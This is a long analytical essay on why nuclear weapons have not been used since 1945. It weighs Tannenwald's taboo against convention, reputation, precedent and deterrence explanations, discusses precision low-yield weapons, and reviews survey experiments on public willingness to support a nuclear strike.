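The Soviet Union had a large conventional army and relied less on nuclear weapons than the United States did, so a rule against using them would restrict it less. Throughout the 1940s and 1950s it proposed such a rule while building its own bombs. In 1950 the communist-led World Peace Council launched the Stockholm petition to ban the bomb, and 500 million people signed it. China's leaders joined the campaign, hoping to make it harder for the United States to use nuclear weapons in Korea.

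Tannenwald thinks Soviet propaganda contributed to the taboo, but that American leaders would have found it much easier to dismiss if Western protesters and developing countries had not been making the same demand. The superpowers also partly trapped themselves, because both felt obliged to attend disarmament talks to look respectable, and the talks kept the case against nuclear weapons in public view.

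The Eisenhower administration fought back with a campaign to make small nuclear weapons ordinary. The previous section described its declarations. It also shipped large numbers of the weapons to Europe, and in December 1954 NATO adopted a plan to use them first against a Soviet conventional attack. In *Foreign Affairs* in October 1957 Dulles wrote that it was now possible "to alter the character of nuclear weapons" by confining the damage to chosen targets. Western governments meanwhile kept peace groups under surveillance, withheld information about radiation and spread some claims that they knew to be false. (The United States may be trying small weapons again: Donlevy (2026), in *New Tactical Nuclear Weapons are a Strategic Blunder*, describes renewed American interest in them.)

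The campaign failed, and the people who ran it admitted this to each other. In May 1957 Dulles told the National Security Council that world opinion was not ready for nuclear weapons in local wars, and that Americans would look like a ruthless military power, "as was Germany earlier", if they used them. In August 1958, when advisers reported enthusiastically on new thermonuclear weapons, Eisenhower answered that the weapons were not as powerful as world opinion. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended testing the same year.

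The United States, the strongest state in the world, opposed the nuclear taboo for years and spent a great deal of money and effort on the alternative, but the taboo grew anyway. This is Tannenwald's most important finding, because many scholars of international relations assume that powerful states write the rules about war to suit themselves.

However, the finding concerns only official policy, which many Americans opposed, including scientists, protesters and, at times, a president. It also applies mainly to the first fifteen years. Once each superpower could devastate the other, both had selfish reasons to want nuclear weapons treated differently from other weapons, and Tannenwald accepts that self-interest was then much of the reason they were.

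### What leaders chose and what became custom

On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, President Truman ordered a halt to further atomic bombing and told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. He later refused to let the armed forces keep the bombs and gave them to a civilian commission, saying "this isn't a military weapon". But he also began a huge nuclear build-up. In later administrations, Robert McNamara and the secretary of state Dean Rusk blocked the development of small nuclear weapons and had electronic locks fitted to prevent unauthorised launches. Both privately opposed using nuclear weapons first, although NATO's strategy depended on a threat to do so.

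The last pathway, repetition, is close to Schelling's mechanism. Tannenwald compares it to custom in international law, where a practice that states follow for long enough becomes a duty. The original reasons need not be moral. A government might hold back because it has too few bombs or fears retaliation, and a later government might still feel bound by the precedent.

Her account relies on these last two pathways more than its emphasis on protest might suggest. The mass movement took off in 1954, after the Korean War had ended, so it can't explain why nobody used an atomic bomb there. Non-use in Korea owed more to Truman, foreign governments and events on the battlefield. Tannenwald says that if Eisenhower had been president before Truman, the taboo might have developed quite differently, or not at all, which suggests that it depended partly on who happened to hold office.

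### How to look for a taboo in an archive

To find out whether the taboo affected decisions, Tannenwald compared four American cases: Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War. In all four, the United States faced an opponent that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Tannenwald set out beforehand what the documents should contain under each explanation. If only material factors mattered, officials would discuss targets, stockpiles, costs and the risk of a wider war. If a taboo mattered, they would also mention it, either because others would punish them for breaking it or as a reason in itself ("we just don't do things like this"). She also asked which officials bore the burden of proof.

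By 1945, American officials had long expected to use the atomic bomb as soon as it was ready. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that it had seemed as legitimate as any other explosive weapon. A few scientists and officials objected to using it without warning, without success. The bombing of Japan therefore serves as a baseline for later changes in attitude. It shows that American leaders could use nuclear weapons without feeling that they were crossing a special line, though it can't show what changed their minds afterwards.

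### Korea, 1950–53

By November 1950, when Chinese troops were driving American forces back, the mood was different. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, were cautious for military reasons: they had few bombs to spare from the defence of Europe, saw few good targets in Korea, and feared that a disappointing result would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. They also cited world opinion. A State Department official warned that an atomic attack might achieve no more than conventional bombing and still do far more political damage, because the world saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". When Truman let slip at a press conference that use of the bomb was under consideration, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, rushed to Washington.

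Some of Truman's advisers wanted to bomb a large dam on the Yalu River, which came close to being the rare target that only a nuclear weapon could destroy. The air force chief of staff, General Hoyt Vandenberg, flew over it and dropped the largest conventional bomb in the American arsenal, which left a small scar on the surface. He reported that only nuclear weapons would work, but according to Rusk, Truman refused to use them.

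Both moral and strategic concerns could explain this restraint, since the dam stood on the Chinese border and attacking it could have widened the war. Truman gave both kinds of reason, recalling that he could not order "the slaughter of 25,000,000" and that he could not give the order for a third world war. Much of the testimony about Truman's circle is also retrospective. Rusk told the story of the dam in a memoir published in 1990, when no one would have been embarrassed to have opposed nuclear use in Korea.

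The records of Eisenhower's National Security Council are better evidence, because note-takers wrote them at the time and the speakers had no outside audience to impress. The council discussed nuclear use seven times in the spring of 1953. Eisenhower suggested the area around Kaesong as a good target. On 31 March he and Dulles agreed that they somehow had to destroy the taboo, and Dulles admitted that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb". The government kept that remark secret until 1996.

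So both men felt constrained by a belief that neither of them shared. It's less clear that the constraint would have held. In May the council approved a contingency plan for attacking China if the peace talks collapsed. American forces would use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their trenches and then hit them with atomic weapons. China accepted terms a few weeks later, before anybody had to decide whether to carry out the plan. Tannenwald concludes that the taboo prevented the casual use of nuclear weapons and allowed time for other things to happen, which seems about as much as the documents support.

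Tannenwald makes a more ambitious argument about the shortage of targets. A research group working with the American command reported in March 1951 that Korea offered many "large targets of opportunity", but that the army was not ready to hit them. Officers who favoured nuclear use were more likely to see targets than those who opposed it. She suggests that moral discomfort had slowed the preparations, and so made nuclear weapons look less useful than they could have been. If so, their military uselessness was partly an effect of the taboo, not a rival explanation for non-use. But the split among officers fits the opposite account equally well, because those who saw no targets had a good reason to oppose nuclear use even without a taboo.

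### Vietnam

During the Vietnam War, the United States had plenty of nuclear warheads and could have used them against ports, bridges and railways. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, later wrote that fear of nuclear retaliation had played very little part in the decision not to use them. Officials feared a wider war with China, but the Joint Chiefs thought that risk was smaller than civilian officials did. They advised in 1964 that nuclear attacks would be much more likely than conventional ones to stop a Chinese advance.

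The documents from the Johnson years contain very little argument about nuclear weapons. In September 1967 a White House official listed seven ways to speed up the war. The last was to use small nuclear weapons to turn part of North Vietnam into a wasteland, an option the official marked "virtually unthinkable". When North Vietnamese troops besieged the marines at Khe Sanh in early 1968, General William Westmoreland set up a secret group to study nuclear options. Washington shut the group down for fear of a leak, but rumours caused an outcry anyway.

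Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, came closest to running an experiment when he described imaginary weapons to State Department planners in 1965. In one, a nuclear explosion above the battlefield would drive metal projectiles into the target, so the enemy would suffer only conventional effects. In another, the explosion would take place in the United States. The planners rejected all of them. Cohen concluded that they objected to setting off a nuclear explosive in anger, wherever it happened and whatever its effects.

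This is striking evidence that the planners cared about the kind of weapon and not the amount of damage, though it does not show why. People who found nuclear weapons repugnant would have reacted this way, but so would people who had no moral objection and believed in Schelling's firebreak, because he also drew the line between kinds of weapon and not amounts of harm.

McNamara explicitly gave a moral reason for not using nuclear weapons. At a 1997 conference, he insisted that world opinion had nothing to do with it and that nuclear use had been "neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable". Tannenwald doubts his claim about world opinion, given how much public opinion affected the rest of the war, but she takes the remark as a sign of how strongly he felt. He also gave a military reason, however, so his statement does not show how much the moral reason mattered by itself.

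Nixon, by contrast, wanted a "knockout blow" and had no evident scruples about how to deliver it. In his memoirs he blamed the public uproar over the war for undermining his escalation plan of autumn 1969. But the crowds that October were protesting against the war as a whole, and the plan also included mining harbours and invading the North, so Nixon would have had to take the protests into account even without the nuclear strikes. When he talked to Kissinger in 1972 about using a nuclear bomb, Tannenwald thinks he was bluffing and that both men knew other people's beliefs constrained them.

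### The Gulf War, 1991

By 1991 senior officials were defending the taboo. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, asked General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, about nuclear options, and Powell recalled answering "Let's not even think about nukes". John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, who was generally hawkish, reportedly said "we just don't do things like that". President Bush privately decided in December 1990 not to retaliate with nuclear or chemical weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones. His officials still hinted at a nuclear response, and American and allied ships in the region carried nearly a thousand nuclear weapons.

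The Gulf War is a poor test, as Tannenwald partly admits, because the coalition was winning without nuclear weapons. She replies that the United States had such good conventional forces partly because it had spent decades avoiding reliance on nuclear ones. This argument has some merit, but a superpower would have wanted good conventional forces anyway. The war does show that the burden of proof had shifted. In 1953 Eisenhower could insist to his sceptical military advisers that the bomb was simply another weapon, but by 1991 people dismissed the few public advocates of nuclear use as cranks.

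### How much the taboo explains

Tannenwald says in her book that the taboo does not explain all of non-use, or even most of it, but that nobody can explain the overall pattern without it. She thinks that without the stigma somebody would likely have used nuclear weapons again during the Cold War, though no document could prove this counterfactual. Some campaigners credit the taboo with more. Parke (2025), who advocates abolition, argues that the taboo, which the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki helped to establish, has prevented nuclear use and that deterrence has not.

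Tannenwald's best evidence comes from officials who disliked the taboo. Officials who want to look humane may exaggerate their scruples, but Dulles had no reason to invent an obstacle to his own policy. Some other hawks are less reliable on this point. General Kenneth Nichols, who lobbied for nuclear use in Korea and found the Joint Chiefs lukewarm, attributed the opposition to "idealistic, moral, or other reasons", but people who lose an argument often prefer to think their opponents were squeamish.

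Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States, an open democracy with a vocal public, where one would expect a moral norm to work best. There are hints of a similar effect in Israel, where the historian Avner Cohen found that leaders in 1967 and 1973 felt a "double sense of prohibition", from the norm abroad and from their own moral code. Tannenwald says it is hard to be certain what Soviet leaders believed, as opposed to what they did.

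### Can people make a focal point?

Tannenwald also uses her history to object to Schelling. She writes that focal points are "not natural or intrinsic" but depend on culture, politics and who the parties are. People had to draw the line between nuclear and conventional weapons, then defend it as engineers made nuclear weapons smaller. She accepts that a norm can serve as a focal point, but thinks only politics can explain why states settled on this one.

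The best reply is that a line people made can still hold because it is salient. A focal point works if everybody notices it and expects the others to notice it, however it came about. People built Grand Central Station, and Schelling's players in New Haven still converged on it as a meeting place. Dulles thought the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons was false, but he had to respect it because other people believed in it. Tannenwald cites Schelling for this point.

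The two accounts are therefore compatible for much of the history. Politics explains how the line got where it is, and salience helps explain how it could restrain people like Nixon, who felt no revulsion. But Tannenwald's objection still matters to anyone who wants to draw a new line or keep an old one. Unlike a river, which stays visible whatever a secretary of state says about it, the line around nuclear weapons was visible in 1960 partly because many people had spent the 1950s contradicting Dulles.

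## Where the explanations predict different behaviour

All the main explanations of nuclear non-use fit the record since 1945, which they were designed to explain. Schelling's convention and Tannenwald's taboo lead to different predictions about events that have not happened, such as a strike with a very small nuclear weapon or a nuclear attack that nobody punishes. Three rival explanations, based on reputation, precedent and plain deterrence, lead to other predictions.

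### Reputation, precedent and retaliation

The political scientist T. V. Paul is among the sceptics who think "taboo" is too strong a word for something that states prepare to do, since people hardly even discuss taboos such as incest or cannibalism. In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Paul (2009) argues that leaders deter themselves, mainly because the weapons' effects are so horrible that using them would ruin a country's reputation. He argues that each decision to refrain makes the next one easier, until the practice acquires some moral force.

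By reputation, Paul means esteem. Deterrence theorists usually mean a reputation for carrying out threats, which dropping a nuclear bomb would presumably improve.

Paul's reputational account explains why the superpowers wanted a record of non-use even while they prepared for nuclear war. Their restraint helped them persuade other countries to do without nuclear weapons, and it made their own near-monopoly look more legitimate. Paul therefore calls the tradition partly "invented". The account's weakness is that a country that used nuclear weapons would lose esteem only if others disapproved, so somebody has to hold the moral norm even if the leader doesn't. That makes it hard to distinguish from Tannenwald's account of men like Dulles, who gave way to scruples they did not share. The two accounts would predict different behaviour if a leader could use a nuclear weapon without anyone tracing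 it, because a taboo would still give the leader a reason to refrain and concern for reputation would not.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, also prefers the term "tradition", and puts more weight on precedent. A state that uses a nuclear weapon shows other states that the weapon is usable, and may be the target next time. On this view restraint depends on interests, which differ between states. The United States has very strong conventional forces, so it would lose a lot if weaker enemies felt free to answer them with nuclear weapons. A government close to defeat has much less to lose. In the earlier inequality, *b* < *pV* + *s*, Paul's leaders worry mostly about *s*, the disgrace, while Sagan's worry about *pV*, the expected loss from ending the tradition.

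The precedent argument resembles Schelling's but relies less on the length of the record. Eighty years of non-use will not stop a state from using nuclear weapons if it would be better off without the tradition.

Sagan's policy advice is similarly conditional. In *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, Sagan (2023) proposes that the United States never use a nuclear weapon on a target that conventional weapons could destroy. This would rule out nearly every nuclear strike, but by itself it would not rule out one on an Iranian site too deep for conventional bombs, as a taboo would. Sagan and others have also argued for a promise not to strike first, which would rule out that strike too.

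Plain deterrence has the advantage that it can work on leaders with no conscience or respect for history. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought it did not even require complicated calculations, since anyone could see that provoking nuclear retaliation would be folly. Deterrence can also protect some countries without nuclear weapons, if they have a nuclear-armed patron. But it depends on leaders understanding their situation and controlling their own forces. The Global Governance Forum (2024) points out that military organisations can follow rigid routines their leaders know nothing about, and that governments often misread each other in a crisis.

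### Four situations

The table shows what each account implies, taking "taboo" in the strict sense. Some of these predictions are inferences not spelled out in the accounts.

| Account | A very small, precise weapon | A new nuclear state | A use that goes unpunished | A use that would save many lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | Restraint holds, because the weapon is still nuclear | Restraint holds if the state expects others to keep the rule | Others may stop keeping the rule | Restraint holds unless the gain outweighs the risk to the rule |
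| Taboo | Leaders hardly consider it | Restraint is weak until leaders or the public share the belief | Restraint holds for as long as people stay appalled | Leaders still refuse |
| Reputation | Restraint weakens, because the user expects less disgrace | Restraint holds if the state wants the world's good opinion | Restraint weakens, because use proved cheap | Restraint weakens, because the user expects forgiveness |
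| Precedent and interest | Restraint holds if the user fears imitation | Restraint holds if the state would suffer from wider nuclear use | States with little to lose may follow | Leaders weigh lives saved now against later danger |
| Deterrence | Restraint weakens if leaders expect little retaliation | Restraint holds only against opponents who can retaliate or have a protector | Use spreads against opponents who cannot retaliate | Restraint holds only if retaliation would cost more than the strike gains |

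New nuclear states ought to be a good test, since they did not help build the tradition. Schelling worried that they might not inherit it. But he also thought that if Iran ever acquired a few warheads, it would find them too precious to waste on killing people, because an unused warhead could make the United States hesitate to attack. He hoped that even terrorists would reason this way, since the scientists building their bomb would spend months in seclusion with little to discuss except how it could be used.

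The taboo may also have local roots. *Does the Nuclear Taboo Constrain India and Pakistan?*, an article republished by the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP, describes a strong moral element in India's nuclear debates, which often invoke Gandhi's nonviolence. But India and Pakistan can each retaliate against the other, and the United States protects South Korea from North Korea. Deterrence alone would predict the newer nuclear states' restraint, so that restraint is weak evidence for or against the other accounts.

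The taboo is harder to apply when a nuclear strike might save lives. Harald Müller, a German scholar of arms control, holds that a taboo has no exceptions. Alexander Montgomery and Charli Carpenter, American political scientists, reply that the taboo on killing people gives way to self-defence, and that the nuclear taboo might likewise give way when a state fears for its survival. If they are right, a leader who sincerely believed in the taboo could still order a strike. People may well think this way, but a rule with such exceptions is no longer a taboo in the strict sense.

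### Why a more precise bomb divides the explanations

The small, precise weapon already exists. In *Nuclear Shibboleths*, Goddard and Larkin (2025) use it to show that even the usual division into rational and moral explanations is too crude. They distinguish two rational mechanisms, *cost* and *credibility*, and three moral ones: the taboo, the protection of civilians, and *norm contestation*, meaning argument over what a norm requires and when it applies.

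America's land-based Minuteman III missile carries a 300-kiloton warhead and typically lands within 120 to 200 metres of its target. The B61-12 bomb has a guided tail that may bring it within five metres, and its crew can set the yield as low as 0.3 kilotons, about a fiftieth of the Hiroshima bomb's. A more accurate bomb can use a lower yield because the distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows roughly with the cube root of the yield. A bomb that lands ten times closer needs only about a thousandth of the yield to do the same damage to a hardened target.

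This could greatly change the number of deaths. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, American specialists in nuclear strategy, estimated that attacking China's missile silos with Minuteman missiles would kill three to four million people, and that using precision weapons might reduce this to as few as 700. They assumed that the bombs would explode in the air, which minimises fallout. Goddard and Larkin warn that any nuclear weapon used on a dense city would still kill enormous numbers of people, and that fire and radiation are unpredictable even in remote places.

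Waltz started with the harm that retaliation would do. If a precise strike does less damage, its victim may respond less violently or not at all, so leaders have less to fear from ordering one. General James Cartwright, who once commanded America's nuclear forces, asked himself whether precision made the weapons more usable and answered, "It could be."

If credibility matters more, precise weapons make nuclear war less likely because they make threats believable. An enemy may not believe that an American president would kill millions of people in response to a small attack, but might well believe in a response that killed a few hundred. Successive American defence secretaries have defended low-yield weapons in roughly these terms.

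A simple example shows how the two mechanisms compete. Suppose a state would gain 10 by attacking and lose 1,000 if the other side retaliated. A 2% chance of retaliation is enough to deter it, since the expected loss is 20. If precise weapons cut the loss from retaliation to 50, the chance has to be above 20%. If better credibility raises the chance from 2% to 30%, the expected loss is 15 and the state still holds back. If the chance rises only to 10%, the expected loss is 5 and the state attacks. A less destructive threat therefore deters only if it is believable enough to make up for the smaller loss, and nobody knows how to measure that in advance.

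When a country has less to lose by using a bomb, its threat to do so can also be more credible. The same bomb might therefore make an enemy more afraid to start a war and its owner readier to strike once a war had begun. If the bomb is accurate enough to destroy the enemy's missiles in their silos, the enemy may decide to fire them first.

The moral explanations differ just as sharply in what they predict. Someone who holds the taboo rejects any nuclear weapon, however small or precise. But if people object to nuclear weapons because they slaughter civilians, a bomb that kills few civilians removes most of their objection, and using it may even seem more decent than fighting a long conventional war. *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse*, an interview published by the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, describes the taboo and harm reduction as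 competing directly.

Campaigners have usually made both objections at once, since both apply to large weapons. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, for example, calls nuclear weapons "the most destructive, inhumane and indiscriminate" ever created. Goddard and Larkin point out that supporters of precise weapons can then argue that, if the trouble with nuclear weapons is that they are indiscriminate, campaigners should welcome one that discriminates. In the 1980s, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter made a similar reply to America's Catholic bishops, who had condemned deterrence for relying on mass slaughter.

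Such arguments can change where people draw the line, so that they might come to sort weapons by how precise they are instead of by whether they are nuclear. Something like this happened to the American norm against assassination after drones made it easy to kill a chosen person far away. Officials did not have to argue that assassination was acceptable, because they called the strikes "targeted killing", justified them as self-defence and stressed how few bystanders died.

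The contestation explanation fits any outcome. Goddard and Larkin accept that precision might make nuclear use more or less likely, depending on who builds the larger coalition, but they don't say who that will be. Still, their argument suggests a warning sign. If officials begin to defend a nuclear weapon by comparing its casualties with those of conventional bombing, the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons is already weakening, even if nobody has used the weapon.

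### After a breach

If a state used a nuclear weapon, how much more likely another use became would depend on whether the record since 1945 is only a pattern of behaviour or also reflects a rule against use.

If it is only a frequency, a formula from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives an estimate. Someone who begins with no idea how often leaders use nuclear weapons when they have the chance, and regards every frequency from 0 to 1 as equally likely, should put the chance on the next occasion at

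(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

where *n* is the number of past occasions and *k* the number of uses. After 20 occasions without use, the chance is 1/22, or about 4.5%. If a state uses a weapon on the 21st, the chance rises to 2/23, or about 8.7%. That is nearly double, but nuclear use is still unlikely, because the 20 clean occasions count for as much as they did before. Another 21 clean ones would bring the estimate back to 1/22.

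Laplace's rule assumes that the underlying frequency stays the same. This is wrong if leaders refrain because others have refrained, since a breach then changes the reasons for the next decision and could strengthen or weaken restraint. Schelling thought that another nuclear attack might repeat the horror of Hiroshima, so that the curse on the weapons returned "with even more weight". Or the weapons might prove effective, especially against an enemy that had none, and people might call them a blessing that had shortened the war and saved lives on both sides. He said that nobody could know which would happen.

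Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely. In the first, horror renews the rule against use and cuts the chance of use on each later occasion to 1%. In the second, the rule collapses and the chance is 50%. Just after the breach, the average is 25.5%, about three times Laplace's figure. If the next five occasions then pass without use, the odds are about 30 to 1 that the rule against use has survived, because that would happen about 95% of the time if horror had renewed it and only once in 32 times if it had collapsed. The chance of use on the next occasion falls below 3%, while Laplace's rule would still give 2/28, or about 7%. The figures are invented, but they show why the first few decisions after a breach would matter much more than later ones.

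The outcome would depend partly on how the weapon was used. Schelling thought it might depend heavily on how carefully the attacker kept to military targets or plainly defensive purposes. An attack that burned a city would therefore probably do more to renew the prohibition than one that sank an invasion fleet and harmed no civilians.

Dulles nearly had such an opportunity in the 1950s, when China threatened the Taiwanese-held island of Quemoy. Schelling imagined the United States using short-range nuclear weapons only against troops at sea or on beaches empty of civilians. He thought that Eisenhower might have authorised this and that European allies would have approved, but China never invaded. He also thought that the taboo would have been firmly established if China had conquered Taiwan while American nuclear weapons stayed in storage.

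There are historical examples of each outcome. Armies used poison gas on a huge scale in the First World War but held it back in Europe in the Second. The restraint on bombing cities broke down. In September 1939 President Roosevelt appealed to the warring countries to spare civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. By 1942 British bombers were aiming at German residential districts. *How Durable Is the Nuclear Weapons Taboo?* (Gibbons and Lieber, 2019) compares the nuclear norm with the one against strategic bombing and concludes that the nuclear norm is much more fragile than most analysts believe. The comparison is worrying, but the bombing norm had no long record of restraint in a major war behind it, and it lacked a line as clear as the one between nuclear and conventional weapons.

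The response of other states would matter too, and deterrence and the taboo imply opposite responses. Nuclear retaliation might restore the fear that deters attacks, but it would also show that nuclear weapons have a proper use, as a punishment. Governments that wanted to save the taboo would do better to isolate the attacker, cut off its trade and fight it with conventional forces. That might be difficult. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, expects that after another nuclear detonation everyone would be scrambling to prevent the next and would abandon abstract reasoning.

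### What a new prohibition would need

Someone who wanted to create a new prohibition would get different advice from each account. If Schelling is right, they should look for a line that everybody can see and that allows no small exceptions, then persuade the parties to keep to it through some early temptations. They might not want a treaty. *Containing the Atom*, an essay on the American official Paul Nitze, reports that Schelling worried that writing down the tradition of non-use would turn it into "lawyers' business". Schelling supported a treaty against nuclear tests, but he valued it mainly as a symbol.

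In Tannenwald's account, restraint requires a long political campaign to disgrace the practice. The campaigners don't have to convert every leader, since Dulles never changed his mind, but they do need enough public support to make leaders like him feel constrained. Such a campaign may also take years to start, since the mass movement against the bomb didn't begin until nine years after Hiroshima.

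If Paul is right, restraint depends on outsiders being able to find out who broke the rule. A government that can act in secret, or plausibly blame somebody else, risks little damage to its reputation. Restraint is also more likely if the effects are horrible enough for people to remember.

The precedent argument works only on parties that expect to suffer if others follow their example. A state that believes its lead is permanent has no such reason to hold back, so the best time to agree on a rule may be before anyone knows who will be ahead. Deterrence requires knowing who attacked and being able to retaliate. Parties to a ban on use can keep the forbidden weapon to punish violators, as nuclear states do, but parties to a ban on possession would need some other punishment.

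The founders of a prohibition also have to decide whether to object to the harm a weapon does or to treat the weapon as belonging to a forbidden category. It is easier to recruit people by describing the harm, but a prohibition based on harm lasts only until engineers build a less harmful version.

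## How strong the nuclear norm is now

If a public held the nuclear taboo in its strict sense, hardly anyone would choose a nuclear strike, whatever it achieved. Political scientists have tested this with survey experiments. They give people a news story about an imaginary war and ask what the country should do. One detail of the story varies at random from reader to reader, so a large difference in answers between versions almost certainly comes from that detail.

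In ordinary polls, which don't describe a hypothetical scenario, people firmly oppose using nuclear weapons. Horschig's *Israel and the Nuclear Norm* cites a poll from March 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine, in which 85% of Central and Eastern Europeans said that no situation could morally justify using them. The experiments give people a reason to abandon that position, usually that a nuclear strike would save the lives of their own country's soldiers.

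### Al-Qaeda, Iran and four publics

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans about a strike on al-Qaeda and varied how much better a nuclear weapon would be than a conventional one at destroying the target. Support for the nuclear strike rose dramatically as its advantage grew. Most opponents of nuclear use seemed to fear that other countries would follow the example and attack America or its allies. Someone can accept this precedent argument, which Sagan favours, without feeling any taboo.

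In July 2015, Sagan and Valentino gave a representative sample of Americans a story modelled on Truman's choice in 1945 (*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, 2017). In the story, Iran attacks an American warship and Congress declares war. The president can either send troops to march on Tehran, which would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city to try to end the war.

In the version where the bombing was conventional and killed 100,000 civilians, 67% of readers preferred it to the invasion. When a single nuclear weapon killed the same number, 56% did. When it killed 2 million, the share was 47.7%, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. Making the strike nuclear lowered support by about 11 percentage points, and killing twenty times as many people lowered it by another eight. Readers cared what kind of weapon was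 used, but far too little for this to be a taboo.

More people would evidently have accepted a president's decision to launch the larger strike than would have ordered it themselves. Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) reported that 60% would approve of killing 2 million Iranians to avoid the invasion. A large majority of those who favoured nuclear use also said the Iranian people bore some responsibility because they had not overthrown their government.

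To test whether these results were peculiar to Americans, Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran an experiment in the United States, Britain, France and Israel (*Kettles of Hawks*, 2022). Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons and the British the least, with the French and Americans roughly level in between. In each country, a majority or near majority would support nuclear use if it worked better than the conventional options, and support fell as civilian deaths rose.

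Foreign disapproval might still restrain a leader whose own public was willing. In 1950, the American policy paper NSC 68 predicted that more people abroad than at home would doubt the justice of a nuclear war. Schwartz (2024), who quotes that prediction, tested the idea by asking people in the United States and India about imaginary nuclear strikes and varying which country carried them out. He reports in Lawfare that support was no lower when an ally or partner used the weapon than when the respondents' own government did. Between 37% and 54% backed nuclear use even by a foreign country. None of the imaginary targets had nuclear weapons, so the finding applies to the cases where deterrence is weakest. In the earlier inequality, *b* < *pV* + *s*, the sanction *s* may be smaller than leaders assume, at least from friendly countries.

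### How much depends on the question

Carpenter and Montgomery reran the Iran experiment and published a more hopeful result in 2020. They changed the wording and prompted some respondents to think about ethics or law before answering. Carpenter (2025), in *US public opinion could tie Trump's hands in war with Iran*, says that support for the attack dropped dramatically after even slight changes in format, and especially after these prompts. UMass Amherst's *Americans Would Oppose War Crimes in a War with Iran* reports that more than 80% of respondents said civilians should never be the object of attack. Carpenter and Montgomery concluded that legal and ethical norms "exert a significant constraining effect" on American opinion (quoted in Goddard and Larkin).

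The rerun seems to have concerned conventional bombing, because Carpenter describes a later version of the question as "this time" about nuclear weapons. If so, it is evidence for the norm that protects civilians, but not much evidence about the nuclear taboo. It also contradicts the earlier result less directly than the two sides' conclusions suggest. Sagan and Valentino, in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, point out that they had found the public's attitudes deeply troubling and had proposed research on what might blunt them. A reminder of the law might do so, though a real president's speech might not include one.

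Reminders also affect soldiers, who would have to carry out the order. In June 2025 researchers at the same university surveyed 818 active-duty American troops. Talking Points Memo's *Majority of US Troops Surveyed Say They’re Aware of Their Duty* reports that 69% of those asked without any lead-in said they would obey an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a city. Among those who had first answered questions about unlawful orders, 56% said they would. In a 2024 survey that also included veterans, about half said they would obey and over a third said they would refuse. Refusing is easier in a questionnaire than in combat, so the share who would really refuse is probably lower. The 13-point gap between the two groups in the 2025 survey is more informative than these totals, because both groups felt the same pressure to sound decent.

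### Buying a strike with soldiers' lives

The largest recent experiment, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), surveyed 2,957 American adults online in the autumn of 2024. It reused the Iran story. In the text, which is in the paper's supplement, Iran sinks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 sailors, the same as the American death toll at Pearl Harbor. American troops invade and are slowly winning when the president considers a "shock strategy", a nuclear strike on Mashhad, Iran's second city, that would save all the soldiers who would otherwise die.

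The researchers varied how many American soldiers would die in the ground war and whether the strike would kill 100,000 civilians or 2 million. One version gave no number of American deaths and mentioned only political tension and public opposition at home. The table gives the share of respondents who chose the strike over the ground war.

| American deaths if the war went on | Strike killing 100,000 | Strike killing 2 million |
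|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 21% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 25% |
| 8,000 | 36% | 32% |
| 20,000 | 46% | 36% |
| 40,000 | 50% | 36% |

Each figure is based on about 200 people, so one near 50% could easily be off by seven points in either direction. The increase down each column is much too large to be chance. When few American lives were at stake, people hardly distinguished between 100,000 Iranian deaths and 2 million.

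The public seems to have weighed costs and benefits, heavily favoring its own side, but it did so inconsistently. In an extra version, the strike cut American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000. It attracted less support than a strike that cut them from 8,000 to zero, though each saved 8,000 soldiers. The researchers had predicted this from prospect theory, a psychological model in which each further death in a large toll feels less important than the one before.

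The researchers then offered everybody both strikes alongside the ground war. Among people who had at first seen only the strike that killed 2 million, total support for a nuclear strike rose from 27.6% to 40%. Of those who had preferred the ground war, 169 switched to the smaller strike. One respondent, who hated thinking this way, called it "kind of like a bargain". Among people who had first seen the smaller strike, total support barely changed, from 31.6% to 32.2%. Both groups now had the same three options, but their support for a nuclear strike differed by almost eight percentage points because of what they had seen first.

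This experimental result supports the worry about precise, low-yield bombs. Someone who had rejected nuclear use may accept a weapon that kills fewer people if it is offered alongside a worse option. Military planners usually present several options, and they are free to include a dreadful one.

The norm is also stronger in some groups than in others. Across the versions in which the strike would save every soldier or the story gave no death toll, 44% of Republicans and 21% of Democrats chose the smaller strike. The difference mostly reflected attitudes to punishment, which the researchers measured with questions about topics such as the death penalty and whether some people deserve to suffer. Among the most punitive respondents, 47% of each party chose the strike. A president's attitude to punishment may therefore matter more than party, though no one has tested this on presidents.

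Half of the respondents refused the smaller strike even when the scenario involved 40,000 American deaths. Of the 99 who chose it, 41 preferred it only slightly and 30 strongly. With many preferences this weak, public support would depend a good deal on what leaders and newspapers said in the week of the decision.

The study describes one autumn, so it can't show whether the taboo is weakening over time, though *Risky Business*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, takes it as a sign that it may be. The closest earlier comparison is the 2015 experiment, in which 56% chose a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 people to save 20,000 soldiers. Support had fallen to 46% in 2024, but the earlier sample was nationally representative and the later one came from an online panel balanced between the parties, so it would be rash to call this a trend.

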